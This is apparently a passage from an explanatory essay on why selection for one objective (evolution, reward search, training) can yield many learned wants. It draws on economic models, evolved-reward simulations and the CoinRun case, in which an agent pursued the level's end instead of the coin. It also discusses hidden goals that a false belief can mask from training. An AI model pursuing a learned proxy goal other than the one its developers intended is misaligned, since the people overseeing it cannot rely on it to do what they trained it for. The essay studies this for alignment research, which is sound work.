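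The two continued their argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where each gave some ground. Cannell grants that some individuals do not pursue fitness at all, but says others pursue it strongly, such as men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay. His critic thinks very few people are like that. Cannell argues that departures in different directions average out across a large population, and would also do so across a large population of AI systems. He says the comparison would fail if a single system took over, as if one medieval person had seized the world by magic. The critic stopped describing evolution as having a "utility function", meaning preferences about the long-run future, since evolution doesn't plan. He still claims that a process selecting hard for one thing produced a planner that pursues something else.

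Katja Grace (2024) writes in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* that selection favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, which includes ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of a mountain as well as genes. Humans might spread to other galaxies and last a very long time, even though their urges evolved for life 200,000 years ago. She thinks humans are doing surprisingly well by this broader standard, though not as well as one could imagine.

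Her standard is so broad that meeting it shows little about what people want. As commenters pointed out, survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so a species with different aims might do just as well. The comparison would also do little to reassure engineers, since it suggests that AI systems will be good at continuing to exist, not that they will do what their makers intended.

Soares instead asks whether people would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does everything the enjoyment evolved to do, only better, with an adjustment to keep them just as attractive to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would not, and he doubts that others would. In a harsher version, you die and something made from your atoms spreads your genes as effectively as possible. To someone who cared only about fitness, this would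 be about the best offer anyone could make. Soares also thinks that parents would go on loving children who somehow moved from flesh to silicon and no longer had genes.

These are thought experiments, but it's hard to believe that many people would accept either bargain. Soares admits that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, since selection would probably have produced it already. His reply doesn't refute Cannell's population figures, because it concerns what humans pursue and the figures measure what humans have brought about. A learned goal is what a creature pursues, so Soares's test is the relevant one for divergence from fitness. Cannell's figures suggest that this divergence has so far done the species little harm.

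### What birth rates show

Contraception is the usual evidence that humans have abandoned fitness, but Sotala finds this evidence weak. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Children are useful workers for farmers but more of a burden for foragers, and farmers have had larger families. A modern couple who stop at one child may therefore be weighing the same desires their ancestors weighed, in conditions that favour a small family.

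The world's average birth rate has nevertheless fallen, from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations. More than half of all countries were below 2.1 that year, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself, and South Korea's rate was about 0.75. Many of the people with the smallest families could afford to raise more children.

Having a small family could still increase fitness if it gave the children such a good start that they left more descendants later. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*, which followed the family lines of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 across four generations. People who had fewer children had descendants who were more successful socially and economically, especially in families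 that were already well off. But these people did not have more descendants, and having more children strongly predicted having more descendants later.

This is good evidence that, in modern Sweden, limiting family size improves descendants' social position but reduces fitness. It comes from one prosperous country over less than a century, so it can't rule out that small, wealthy families would do better through a famine or a war. But it counts against the idea that people who have few children are maximising fitness indirectly.

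Birth figures, whether high or low, are evidence about whether human goals have diverged from fitness, not about how many goals people have. A couple with eight children may want music, friends and a good reputation as much as a couple with one. Cannell does not dispute that people want many things. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he thinks that working out every act from fitness would take too much computation, at least for a brain that runs on about 20 watts. He thinks the brain instead pursues a complicated proxy for fitness, which varies from person to person, and that humans have many wants because this was a good way to spread genes.

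## Why selection for one outcome can favour many wants

The views described so far first differ over why a complicated proxy, made up of many motives, might have served human genes better than a plain wish to spread them. Yudkowsky's informal answer was that human ancestors could not foresee distant results. Some economists had already worked out a similar answer mathematically. Their textbook agent has preferences and calculates how best to satisfy them, so these economists were puzzled that natural selection had produced people who care about anything besides descendants.

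Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that a creature's liking for an act can make up for its ignorance of the act's consequences.

### One choice and one rule for judging it

In their model, an agent accepts or rejects a single option, usually a chance to eat. Success means living long enough to reproduce, and it has probability *p* if the agent accepts and *q* if it rejects. These probabilities vary between occasions. For example, a rival guarding the food lowers *p*, and a drought that makes it dangerous to go without food lowers *q*. The agent observes only a noisy signal of each probability, and the crucial restriction is that it must turn both signals into estimates by the same rule, φ. An ideal reasoner would give less weight to an unreliable signal, but this agent isn't born knowing which signals are reliable.

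The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. It may also get some satisfaction, *y*, from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. If δ is its estimate of *p* minus its estimate of *q*, it accepts whenever

*y* + δ > 0.

Agents inherit different values of *y*, and those that succeed most often come to dominate the population. Ideally, an agent would accept whenever the true difference, Δ = *p* − *q*, is positive. Samuelson and Swinkels prove, as their Proposition 1, that the best *y* satisfies

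E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0,

where E is the average over all the occasions on which the condition after the bar holds. An agent with a liking of *y* is undecided when it thinks that accepting is worse by exactly *y*. The equation requires that on those occasions the two choices really are equally good on average. If accepting were better, a slightly stronger liking would produce more successes, and if it were worse, a slightly weaker one would. So the best *y* is zero only if the agent is right, on average, when it judges the two choices to be equal. Otherwise selection favours a liking or, if *y* is negative, an aversion.

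A small liking for food can change only close decisions, so only those determine whether it helps. A creature may therefore overrate food in general and still benefit from a stronger appetite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true advantage of eating is 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is the creature's estimate of that advantage. A creature whose estimate is usually about 0.4 overrates food, since the true advantage is then 0.3. But when its estimate is −0.2, eating and not eating are equally good, so its best liking is 0.2. If its estimates were less informative, with a true advantage of 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best liking would be 1, enough to override any estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds.

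### A worked example

In one of their examples, the chance of success from accepting is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. Rejecting always has a one-in-three chance of success, but the agent's signal about rejecting is random noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent treats both signals as the true chances of success.

With no liking for the act, the agent accepts an option whenever *p* is higher than the noise, which happens with probability *p*. It accepts and succeeds with probability *p*², and rejects and succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/3. Over all values of *p*, these average 1/3 and 1/6, so the agent succeeds half the time, the same rate as if it accepted every option without looking.

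An agent with a liking of *y* is undecided when the noise exceeds *p* by exactly *y*. The noise is at most 1, so *p* then lies between 0 and 1 − *y* and averages (1 − *y*)/2. Proposition 1 requires this average to equal the one-in-three chance from rejecting, so the best *y* is one third.

An agent that always rejects succeeds one time in three, and each acceptance changes its chance of success by *p* − 1/3. With a liking of one third, the agent accepts with probability *p* + 1/3 when *p* is below two thirds, and always accepts when *p* is higher. Acceptances in the lower range add 2/81 to the success rate and those in the upper range add 1/6, raising it from 1/3 to about 0.525.

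An agent that knew its true chance of success after rejecting would not need a liking. It would accept whenever *p* was above one third, which happens two thirds of the time, and succeed in two thirds of those cases on average. Its overall success rate would be 4/9 from accepting plus 1/9 from rejecting, or about 0.556.

| Agent | Accepts when | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No liking for the act | *p* > noise | 0.500 |
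| A liking of one third | *p* + 1/3 > noise | 0.525 |
| Knows that rejecting succeeds one time in three | *p* > 1/3 | 0.556 |

The liking thus recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through ignorance. A better φ couldn't do this. Under any rule that turns a higher signal into a higher estimate, an agent without a liking accepts exactly when the signal for accepting is the higher of the two, so its success rate stays at 0.500. To do better, it would need two rules, so that it could ignore the noise while still using the good signal.

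The same calculation gives a best liking of 1 − 2*q* when rejecting succeeds with some other fixed probability *q*. If going without food succeeds only one time in ten, the best liking is 0.8. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the best liking is −0.8, which is a strong aversion. It is zero only when *q* is one half. Selection for a single outcome can therefore favour many wants, because a creature that faces many kinds of situation, and misjudges them in different ways, would benefit from a separate liking or aversion for almost every one.

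### Which acts need a liking of their own

A creature doesn't need to like every useful act. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it will court even if it doesn't enjoy courtship for its own sake. Liking an act for its own sake is useful when the creature doesn't understand what the act leads to.

Selection can favour two different wants for a single food. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak within reach with one that the agent would have to hunt for. In their example, passing up either steak succeeds half the time, and the agent's signal about that chance is noise. Going for either steak succeeds nine times in sixteen on average, but the chance ranges from 3/8 to 3/4 for the steak within reach and from 1/8 to 1 for the hunt. The agent perceives this chance exactly, which is more useful for the hunt because the chance varies more.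 The best push towards eating is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak within reach.

A liking for steak can't produce both on its own, but a liking of 1/8 can if the agent also feels a discomfort of 1/4 whenever it leaves a steak in front of it uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels think temptation works this way, which would explain why people find it hard to resist cashews on the coffee table but easy to leave them in the pantry.

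They apply similar reasoning to fear. Suppose a snake bite is always fatal, but a traveller crossing an infested swamp has a one in a thousand chance of being bitten each time and otherwise notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but most people who eat it survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no warning before the fatal bite. Selection should therefore favour an inborn fear of snakes over an inborn fear of mushrooms, which fits what most people fear.

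### Why creatures can't learn from their offspring

A creature might instead begin with a wish for offspring and learn from experience which acts produce them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, show why this works badly. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability two thirds and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability one third and one otherwise. A creature tries each option once and commits to the one that did better, or chooses at random if they tie. A does better with probability 4/9 and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the creature commits to B, the worse option, one third of the time.

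A creature born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. It averages 5/3 offspring after the choice, against 14/9 for the experimenter. If the same advantage held for ten generations, its line would be almost twice as large as the experimenter's. The liking reflects the experience of many ancestors, each of whom had too few offspring to learn much alone.

As Samuelson and Swinkels observe, people also cannot learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use the knowledge, and a famine may follow even many generations of plenty.

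Because food arrives much more often than offspring do, an inborn liking for food gives a creature something it can learn from every day. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success and came within 5% of the best possible result. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), he proved that individuals with suitable preferences can adapt to any such unknown chances using a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about probabilities.

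Robson compares such likings to the scores in Deep Blue, a chess computer. Deep Blue could consider all combinations of moves only a short way ahead, so it scored the resulting positions by the pieces left and their arrangement. He suggests that such scores could come from analysing many complete games and scoring each feature by how much it contributes to the chance of winning. A program that could calculate every line to the end would need to score only wins, draws and losses.

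### Knowledge split between ancestors and the individual

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, start from two kinds of knowledge. Long selection can build in the effects of lasting facts, such as that fatty food supplies energy. Only the individual can find out where today's food is. (They describe selection as a player called "Nature" who knows things, but intend this as a metaphor for trial and error.)

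Their simplest example can describe an animal deciding how much fat to store for winter. Let *x* be the amount it stores and σ the ideal amount, with fitness falling as the square of the difference between them. The experience of its ancestors points to an amount *s*, and its own observations point to *t*. The best choice is λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ is the ancestral information's share of the total precision. The animal does not know *s*, but it will make this choice if it maximises the expected value of

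fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)](*x* − *s*)².

The added term amounts to a dislike of being fatter or thinner than *s*. Suppose *s* is 10 kilograms and *t* is 4. If both sources are equally precise, the dislike has a weight of 1 and the animal stores 7 kilograms. If the ancestral information is nine times as precise, the weight is 9 and the animal stores 9.4.

When the animal makes two unrelated decisions, the formula needs two such terms, each with its own weight. The general theorem assumes, among other things, that more of one action never makes another less worthwhile, and it has a term for every kind of action. So the number of wants can grow with the number of matters on which ancestral experience adds to what the individual can observe. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall.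 The hiker's own judgement is more useful at the river, because there are many good reasons to cross a river and few to approach a bear.

In both models, the agent still values success or fitness itself alongside its other wants, but hardly any human does. In Rayo and Robson's formula, the weight on the other wants grows without limit as the individual's own information becomes relatively worthless, which suggests how the concern for fitness could fade. An ancestor with no concept of fitness also could not have wanted it. Still, the models explain why selection would add other wants better than they explain why humans rarely want fitness itself.

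### When wants should multiply

Many wants are useful when situations vary and the creature understands them poorly. Both conditions are needed. A creature that judged every situation correctly would need only the wish for success, however varied its world. Samuelson and Swinkels note that if *p* and *q* never changed, the problem would be trivial, because rewarding the right act or penalising the wrong one would be enough. A creature that spent its life beside one safe berry bush, for example, would need only a liking for berries. That goal is narrow but still a proxy, because the creature would go on wanting the berries if they stopped nourishing it.

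This supports the argument from open environments, but adds the condition that a rich environment multiplies wants only where the creature does not fully understand it. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) likewise argues that selection tends to favour preferences when an environment is complex in ways that matter to an animal and the animal can do many things with different drawbacks and benefits. His argument concerns why animals have preferences at all, and is compatible with their having only a few.

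The number of wants also has an upper limit. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that selection can't fit a separate liking to every situation, because the way to get food may change faster than genes do. Each liking therefore has to cover many situations that differ in detail. The model predicts a collection of fairly crude wants, which is roughly what psychologists' lists of human motives contain.

Old wants can persist after understanding improves. *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (Korb and Brumley, 2015) reports a simulation of the Samuelson–Swinkels model in which agents started with too low an estimate of an act's value. The strength of their liking for the act averaged 0.84 by the end when the liking began to evolve before the ability to predict the act's results, compared with 0.40 when prediction began to evolve first. The underlying chances were fixed throughout each run,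 so an unnecessarily strong liking may have done the agents no harm, leaving little selection against it. Korb and Brumley also accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of treating the strength of a liking as unrelated to the value of the act. This seems unfair, because Samuelson and Swinkels expect valuable choices to have strong likings and use this to explain the urge to flee dangerous animals.

### Does this carry over to trained networks?

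Page argued in October 2026 that AI engineers face "a closely related problem" to the one natural selection faced. He warns that evolution has no purpose, but because selection pushes it in a direction, he thinks it is useful to ask what a designer in evolution's position would have to do. Robson's arithmetic shows on a small scale why such a designer would not just list the right responses. Separate instructions for every pair of 100 foods would take 4,950 rules, while scoring each food by how much the creature likes it takes only 100 numbers.

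Page objects to giving an agent the designer's ultimate goal because the agent would have to do too much calculation. Samuelson and Swinkels see the main obstacle as the difficulty of supplying, through genes, the knowledge the calculation needs. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, an overview of this research, mentions limits of both kinds. Faster computers ease the first problem, but the second depends on how training works.

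Selection can easily increase a species' liking for carrots a little by favouring individuals who already like them more. Giving the species an understanding of vitamin A is much harder. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that the basics of grammar fit into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what people know about nutrition would take thousands. A language model can learn from those thousands of pages. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that store a network's knowledge as readily as those that store its goals, so it can correct mistakes by improving that knowledge as well as by adding likings. In the worked example, teaching the network that rejecting succeeds one time in three could achieve 0.556, whereas the best liking achieves only 0.525.

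Training can also make up for the shortage of outcomes. If Robson and Robalino's creature could try each option a hundred times, its chance of committing to the worse one would drop from one in three to less than one in a million. Networks often train on far more attempts than that. Outcomes become scarce again when an engineer trains a system on tasks that take days and scores only the final result.

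Taken at face value, the model gives less reason to expect many wants in a well-trained network than in an animal. Rayo and Robson's analysis supports this, since an agent with all the relevant information needs no goal except fitness. But a network that works in an open environment will meet situations it doesn't understand, and the model predicts that extra wants would be useful there.

A network may also have a liking that it could manage without. Suppose a network in the worked example has learned to ignore the noise, but believes that rejecting succeeds half the time and has a liking of 1/6 for accepting. It will accept when *p* + 1/6 is more than 1/2, that is, when *p* is more than 1/3. It therefore makes the same choices as a network with the true belief and no liking, and has the same success rate of 0.556. Training that scores only the choices doesn't favour either network. Hubinger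 and colleagues described the same ambiguity, except that here a false belief hides the extra want.

An engineer could expose the difference by changing the situation. Suppose rejecting now succeeds two times in three, and both networks learn this. The one that wants only success will accept when *p* is above two thirds, or a third of the time. The one with the liking will accept when *p* is above one half, or half of the time, because learning the new odds corrected its belief but didn't remove its liking. None of these economists trained a network, so we can't tell from their models which of the two gradient descent would usually produce.

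## What simulated evolution shows about rich and poor environments

Computer scientists have simulated creatures much like the ones these economists described. An outer search takes the place of natural selection and sets what an agent finds rewarding, and the agent learns from those rewards over its lifetime. The experimenters control both the measure of success and everything in the agent's world, so in principle they could keep the measure fixed, enlarge the world and count how many kinds of reward the search favours. That would help show whether many wants come from the objective or from the environment, but the simulations so far have done only part of this experiment.

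### Choosing rewards by their results

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced a framework for such searches, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) stated it more generally. An agent with the reward function *r* lives in an environment picked at random from a set. Its life leaves a history *h*, the record of everything it saw and did, and a fitness function *F* scores that history, for example by counting meals. The best reward function is

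*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)],

where the search covers every reward function the agent could have, and the average E covers both the choice of environment and the luck of each life. The agent learns only from *r*, and *F* plays no part in its learning.

One of the candidates rewards fitness itself, say with 1 for each meal and 0 for everything else. The winner can never do worse than this candidate, because the search picks the highest average from a set that includes it. A reward for fitness alone would do as well as any other if the agent lived long enough in an unchanging world, saw everything relevant and had a learning method certain to find the best behaviour. Singh and colleagues therefore regard other rewards largely as compensation for an agent's limits, such as a short life or poor senses, much as likings compensate for ignorance in the economic model.

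### Three worlds in which only food counts

The simplest experiment is about thirst. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Within a life, food is always in one corner and water in another, but these corners differ between lives. Eating relieves hunger for a single step, and fitness rises by one on each step without hunger. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst has a one in ten chance of returning on each step.

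Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions in this world. The most successful one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst carried a penalty of 0.04. Every function that outperformed the best food-only one also penalised thirst. But agents penalised heavily for thirst drank so often that they hardly ate.

In the boxes experiment, the agent lives on the same grid, but two of the four corners contain boxes. When the agent opens a closed box, it has one step to eat the food inside before the food escapes. The empty box then has a one in ten chance of closing on each step, and it contains food again once closed. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and the boxes provide food throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes hold no food until halfway through.

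This time, Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. Each could depend on the state of the boxes and on the agent's hunger, but not on the agent's position. These are the values that won:

| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout life | Food in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
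| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both versions, a hungry agent gets more reward for having just opened a box than for any other hungry state, even if it then fails to eat. The differences between rewards matter more than whether they are negative, since adding the same amount to every reward would leave the best behaviour unchanged. But negative rewards do help the agent learn. It starts out expecting a reward of roughly zero from any action, so an action that has brought a small negative reward looks worse than one it has never tried, and it keeps exploring. The best reward function based on food alone encouraged exploration in the same way, with a small penalty for every hungry step. Some of the numbers in a winning reward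 function are therefore aids to learning and shouldn't count as wants.

Agents with the winning rewards ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for food mostly waited beside one box for it to close. When the boxes were empty for the first half of life, the winning agents opened them anyway, so they knew the routes when food appeared and started eating at once. The food-only agents still had to learn how to get food from the boxes. But a stronger liking for opening boxes was not always better. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents neglected to eat.

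The last of these worlds has nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the same square. It plans its moves well, but it assumes that what it currently sees is all there is to know, so it expects food where it has found food before.

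Here the search could combine two rewards, one for having just eaten and one for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The winning combination gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Repeating an action in the same place after ten steps therefore earned about 0.89, roughly six times as much as eating a worm. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this combination ate 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they got stuck.

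So the agents that valued food most got the least of it. This fits older observations of animals that Singh and colleagues cite. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and curiosity does not fade when exploring stops bringing food. Both findings count against psychologists' earlier attempts to explain curiosity as something animals learn because exploring has led to food.

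### What the three worlds have in common

All three worlds had essentially the same measure of success, food eaten, but the winning rewards differed. In each world, the search added a reward that dealt with the obstacle between the agent and its food: thirst, a closed box or a worm it could not see. This supports the view that the environment determines which extra wants are useful.

It also counts against a strong version of that view, in which a poor environment leaves room for only one goal. The environment had only nine squares and a worm, yet selection for food alone still favoured a second, much larger reward for novelty. The world's size mattered less than the mismatch between the world and the agent. An agent that could remember where it had already looked would have had less need for a novelty reward.

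The rewards for drinking and opening boxes concern things in the agent's own small world, like the chess program's possible liking for taking queens. The love of novelty depends only on what the agent has done recently. This agent could represent nothing beyond its nine squares, but if a more capable learner acquired the same taste in a closed environment and then moved to an open one, it would have a reason to explore everything there. A narrow environment might therefore produce a want that extends beyond it, though the experiment did not test this.

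Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between wanting something because it serves a biological need and wanting it for its own sake. Sex is more closely connected to reproduction than childhood play is, but both only predict reproductive success.

These experiments have an important weakness as evidence about breadth, because the experimenters built each obstacle and then chose a small set of possible rewards that included the remedy. The search had only two rewards to combine, so the agent with the worm could end up with at most two wants. The searches also compared nearly all the candidates, without reproduction or mutation, so they show which rewards selection would favour but not whether evolution would find them.

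### Details that made no difference

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) addressed part of this weakness by letting reward functions evolve. Niekum reused the world with food and water but represented each reward function as a small computer program. Programs that produced well-fed agents left altered copies in the next generation. When the programs could use only the agent's hunger and thirst, as in the original experiment, evolution found a better reward function than the earlier search had, because it wasn't limited to a fixed list of values. When they could also use the agent's position, evolution was slower at first, but after about ten generations it had found a slightly better one.

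He also gave the programs two or four extra inputs, which were random whole numbers between 0 and 4 unrelated to food. Progress slowed only a little, and the programs seem to have evolved to ignore them. These are early results from one tiny world, but they suggest that variety produces extra wants only if it affects success, as the argument from open environments assumes.

### Inherited goals in a world with predators

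David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 simulation is the best-known early one in which goals evolve. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes how it worked. Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each had two small neural networks. An *evaluation network* scored how good the agent's situation was, and an *action network* selected its next move. The agent inherited the evaluation network, which stayed the same for life and so represented its inborn goals. It also inherited a starting version of the action network, which it adjusted whenever the score rose or fell.

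In Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents that found enough food and escaped the predators could reproduce, and the rest died. There was no written fitness function. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Early in a run, the genes that made an agent judge it good to be near food hardly varied across the population, because agents needed that goal to learn to approach food. Later, agents were born inclined to approach food. The genes for this inclination then became uniform, while those for the goal began to vary. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

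Ackley and Littman called a related effect *shielding*. If inborn behaviour already keeps an agent alive, selection does little to correct its goals, even bad ones. Selection on a single criterion could therefore leave a population with various odd goals, which might begin to matter when the agents met a situation their inborn behaviour didn't cover.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original work left out the learning rates, the program code and any statistical tests. In their version, each network receives 28 inputs, including the nearest object of each kind in each of four directions and the agent's health and energy. The evaluation network gives each input its own weight, so an agent can be born with many separate likes and dislikes. Neither team reported how many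 of these preferences mattered.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent and stopped any population still alive after 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning survived for 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone. Those with evolution alone survived for 837, fewer than agents that wandered at random (864). This matches the original ranking of the three, but adding evolution to learning increased survival time by only about 6%. Replacing both networks in the agents' brains with short lists of soft if-then rules made a bigger difference, as populations that evolved and learned then survived for 1,277 steps.

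The new trials ran for at most 2,000 steps, which left little time for evolution. Ackley and Littman saw some of their effects only after more than three million steps, so we can't tell from the new trials whether the drift in inherited goals would happen again. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave that question for longer runs.

### Thirteen rewards and one victory

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used the same combination of evolution and learning on a much larger scale. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. The agents received only the screen's pixels and their points, and the game generated a new map for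 nearly every match.

A game lasts five minutes, or about 4,500 of an agent's actions, and has one result. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a teammate score. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards, while an outer search selected agents only by whether their teams won. When one agent fell clearly behind another, it became a copy of the stronger one, and each copied reward then had a 5% chance of going up or down by a fifth. The researchers describe the internal rewards as a proxy for winning.

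After about 450,000 games, the agents beat strong human players, with a pair of agents capturing an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Much of that advantage came from features other than the evolved rewards, such as a memory that worked on two timescales. A better measure of the rewards' effect is a comparison between two simpler sets of agents that differed only in whether they used evolved rewards or the game's standard points. In a version of the game without opponents, which neither set had practised, the agents with evolved rewards scored 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for those with standard points.

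The balance of the rewards also changed during training. Early on, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later, that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other side score both doubled. The agents also began to defend their base more. The outer objective and the rules stayed the same, but the agents and their opponents had improved. This is good evidence that the most useful mix of proxies depends on the circumstances, even when the measure of success doesn't change.

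The experiment is much weaker evidence that selection for winning creates many wants. The researchers decided in advance which of 13 events were good and which were bad, and gave every agent a reward or penalty for each. The search changed these values by a fifth at a time, which could make them larger or smaller but could never reverse them or bring them to zero. Every agent was therefore bound to end up with 13 rewards and penalties, however few it needed. Despite the thousands of different maps, all 13 concerned flags and tags, because the search could only adjust the values it was given.

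### Keeping wants separate

Human wants are numerous and often conflict. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues tested whether an agent does better to pursue its needs separately or to combine them into one overall score. Their agents had to keep several bodily variables in balance, as an animal must with water, warmth and energy. Some agents were collections of smaller learners, each responsible for one need, while others were single learners that handled all the needs together. Across a variety of simulated environments, the collections were much better at meeting their needs.

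This is one reason a creature with many needs might benefit from keeping them as separate wants. *Scalar reward is not enough* made a similar argument, and the experiment gives it some support. But Dulberg and colleagues gave their agents several needs from the start, so the objective was already broad. The result helps explain why many wants might stay separate, but it doesn't explain why selection for one thing would produce them.

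More recently, Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, proposed a method for updating an agent's rewards as it learns, and tested it in a simplified ecosystem. The motivation is that it is hard to identify what drives behaviour in a complex world, where goals arise from within and shift with the surroundings. Rewards that change in this way are closer to the human case than fixed rewards are, since people acquire tastes for things like violins and crosswords. But the method is meant to help agents adapt, and an agent could adapt well by replacing one goal with another, without gaining more goals overall.

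### A narrow game and a single wrong goal

Most of these simulations used an outer search to choose rewards for an inner learner. They therefore model natural selection shaping a brain, or engineers adjusting a reward function, better than they model gradient descent changing a network directly. Pope and Byrnes stress this difference. The goal an agent learns may also differ from its reward. An agent rewarded for opening boxes may come to want open boxes, or something that usually accompanies them.

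Langosco and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the scarce keys, studied that last step in 2022 with a simple video game called CoinRun. They left out the outer search and kept the reward fixed. An agent ran and jumped through levels full of obstacles and got a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level, because it had learned to pursue that place instead of the coin.

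CoinRun is a clear example of an agent learning a wrong goal that was still narrow. The objective and the environment were both narrow, and nothing in the result suggests that the agent acquired more than one aim, or any aim outside the game.

The agent trained on computer-generated levels with many arrangements of walls and monsters, but this variety didn't teach it the difference between the coin and the end of the level, because the two always went together. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common. This supports Ngo and colleagues' view that varied training removes misleading correlations, as long as the variety separates the things the agent might confuse.

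The boxes and CoinRun experiments have different results, but they don't contradict each other because they enrich the environment in different ways. New obstacles can make additional rewards useful, while varying where the coin appears can rule out a mistaken goal. The environments of human ancestors had plenty of both kinds of variation.

### How to separate the environment from the objective

None of these experiments varied the breadth of the environment while keeping everything else the same. The two versions of the boxes experiment come closest to keeping the rest fixed, since they share a fitness function, a learning method and a set of possible rewards, but they differ in when food appears, not in how many kinds of things affect success. The three worlds of Singh and colleagues have different obstacles, but they also have different possible rewards and, for the worm, a different kind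 of learner.

A cleaner test could build on Niekum's method. Researchers would give the evolving programs a long list of events that they might reward, most of them useless at first, and always measure fitness by food eaten. They would then add obstacles one at a time, such as thirst, closed boxes, hidden worms and predators, and count how many events the winning reward functions used. If that number stayed near one in a world without obstacles and rose as they were added, the environment would be producing the wider range of rewards. If the winning agents had many rewards even without obstacles, the environment would be less likely to be the cause, but the agents' own limits could still be responsible, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with agents that had longer lives and better senses.

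Researchers would also have to find out what the agents had learned to pursue, because counting rewards doesn't measure how many goals the agents have. That would mean moving the trained agents to new situations, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and watching whether they still opened boxes that no longer held food.

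## What happens when someone chooses the selection criteria and the data

Langosco and colleagues largely corrected their agent's mistake by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. They could do this because they knew which goal they wanted and could see that the agent was pursuing another. Nobody oversaw human evolution in this way, so nobody could deliberately separate sweetness from nourishment to teach our ancestors the difference. Several critics of the argument from evolution think this is the most important difference between evolution and AI training. If they are right, cases in which people chose what to select for should be better evidence, and animal breeding provides many.

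### Breeding as a closer comparison

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed this comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky. He thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for training, mainly because people can shape training on purpose. He imagines breeders who select humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks these humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour we see in people today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he expects it would fail only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

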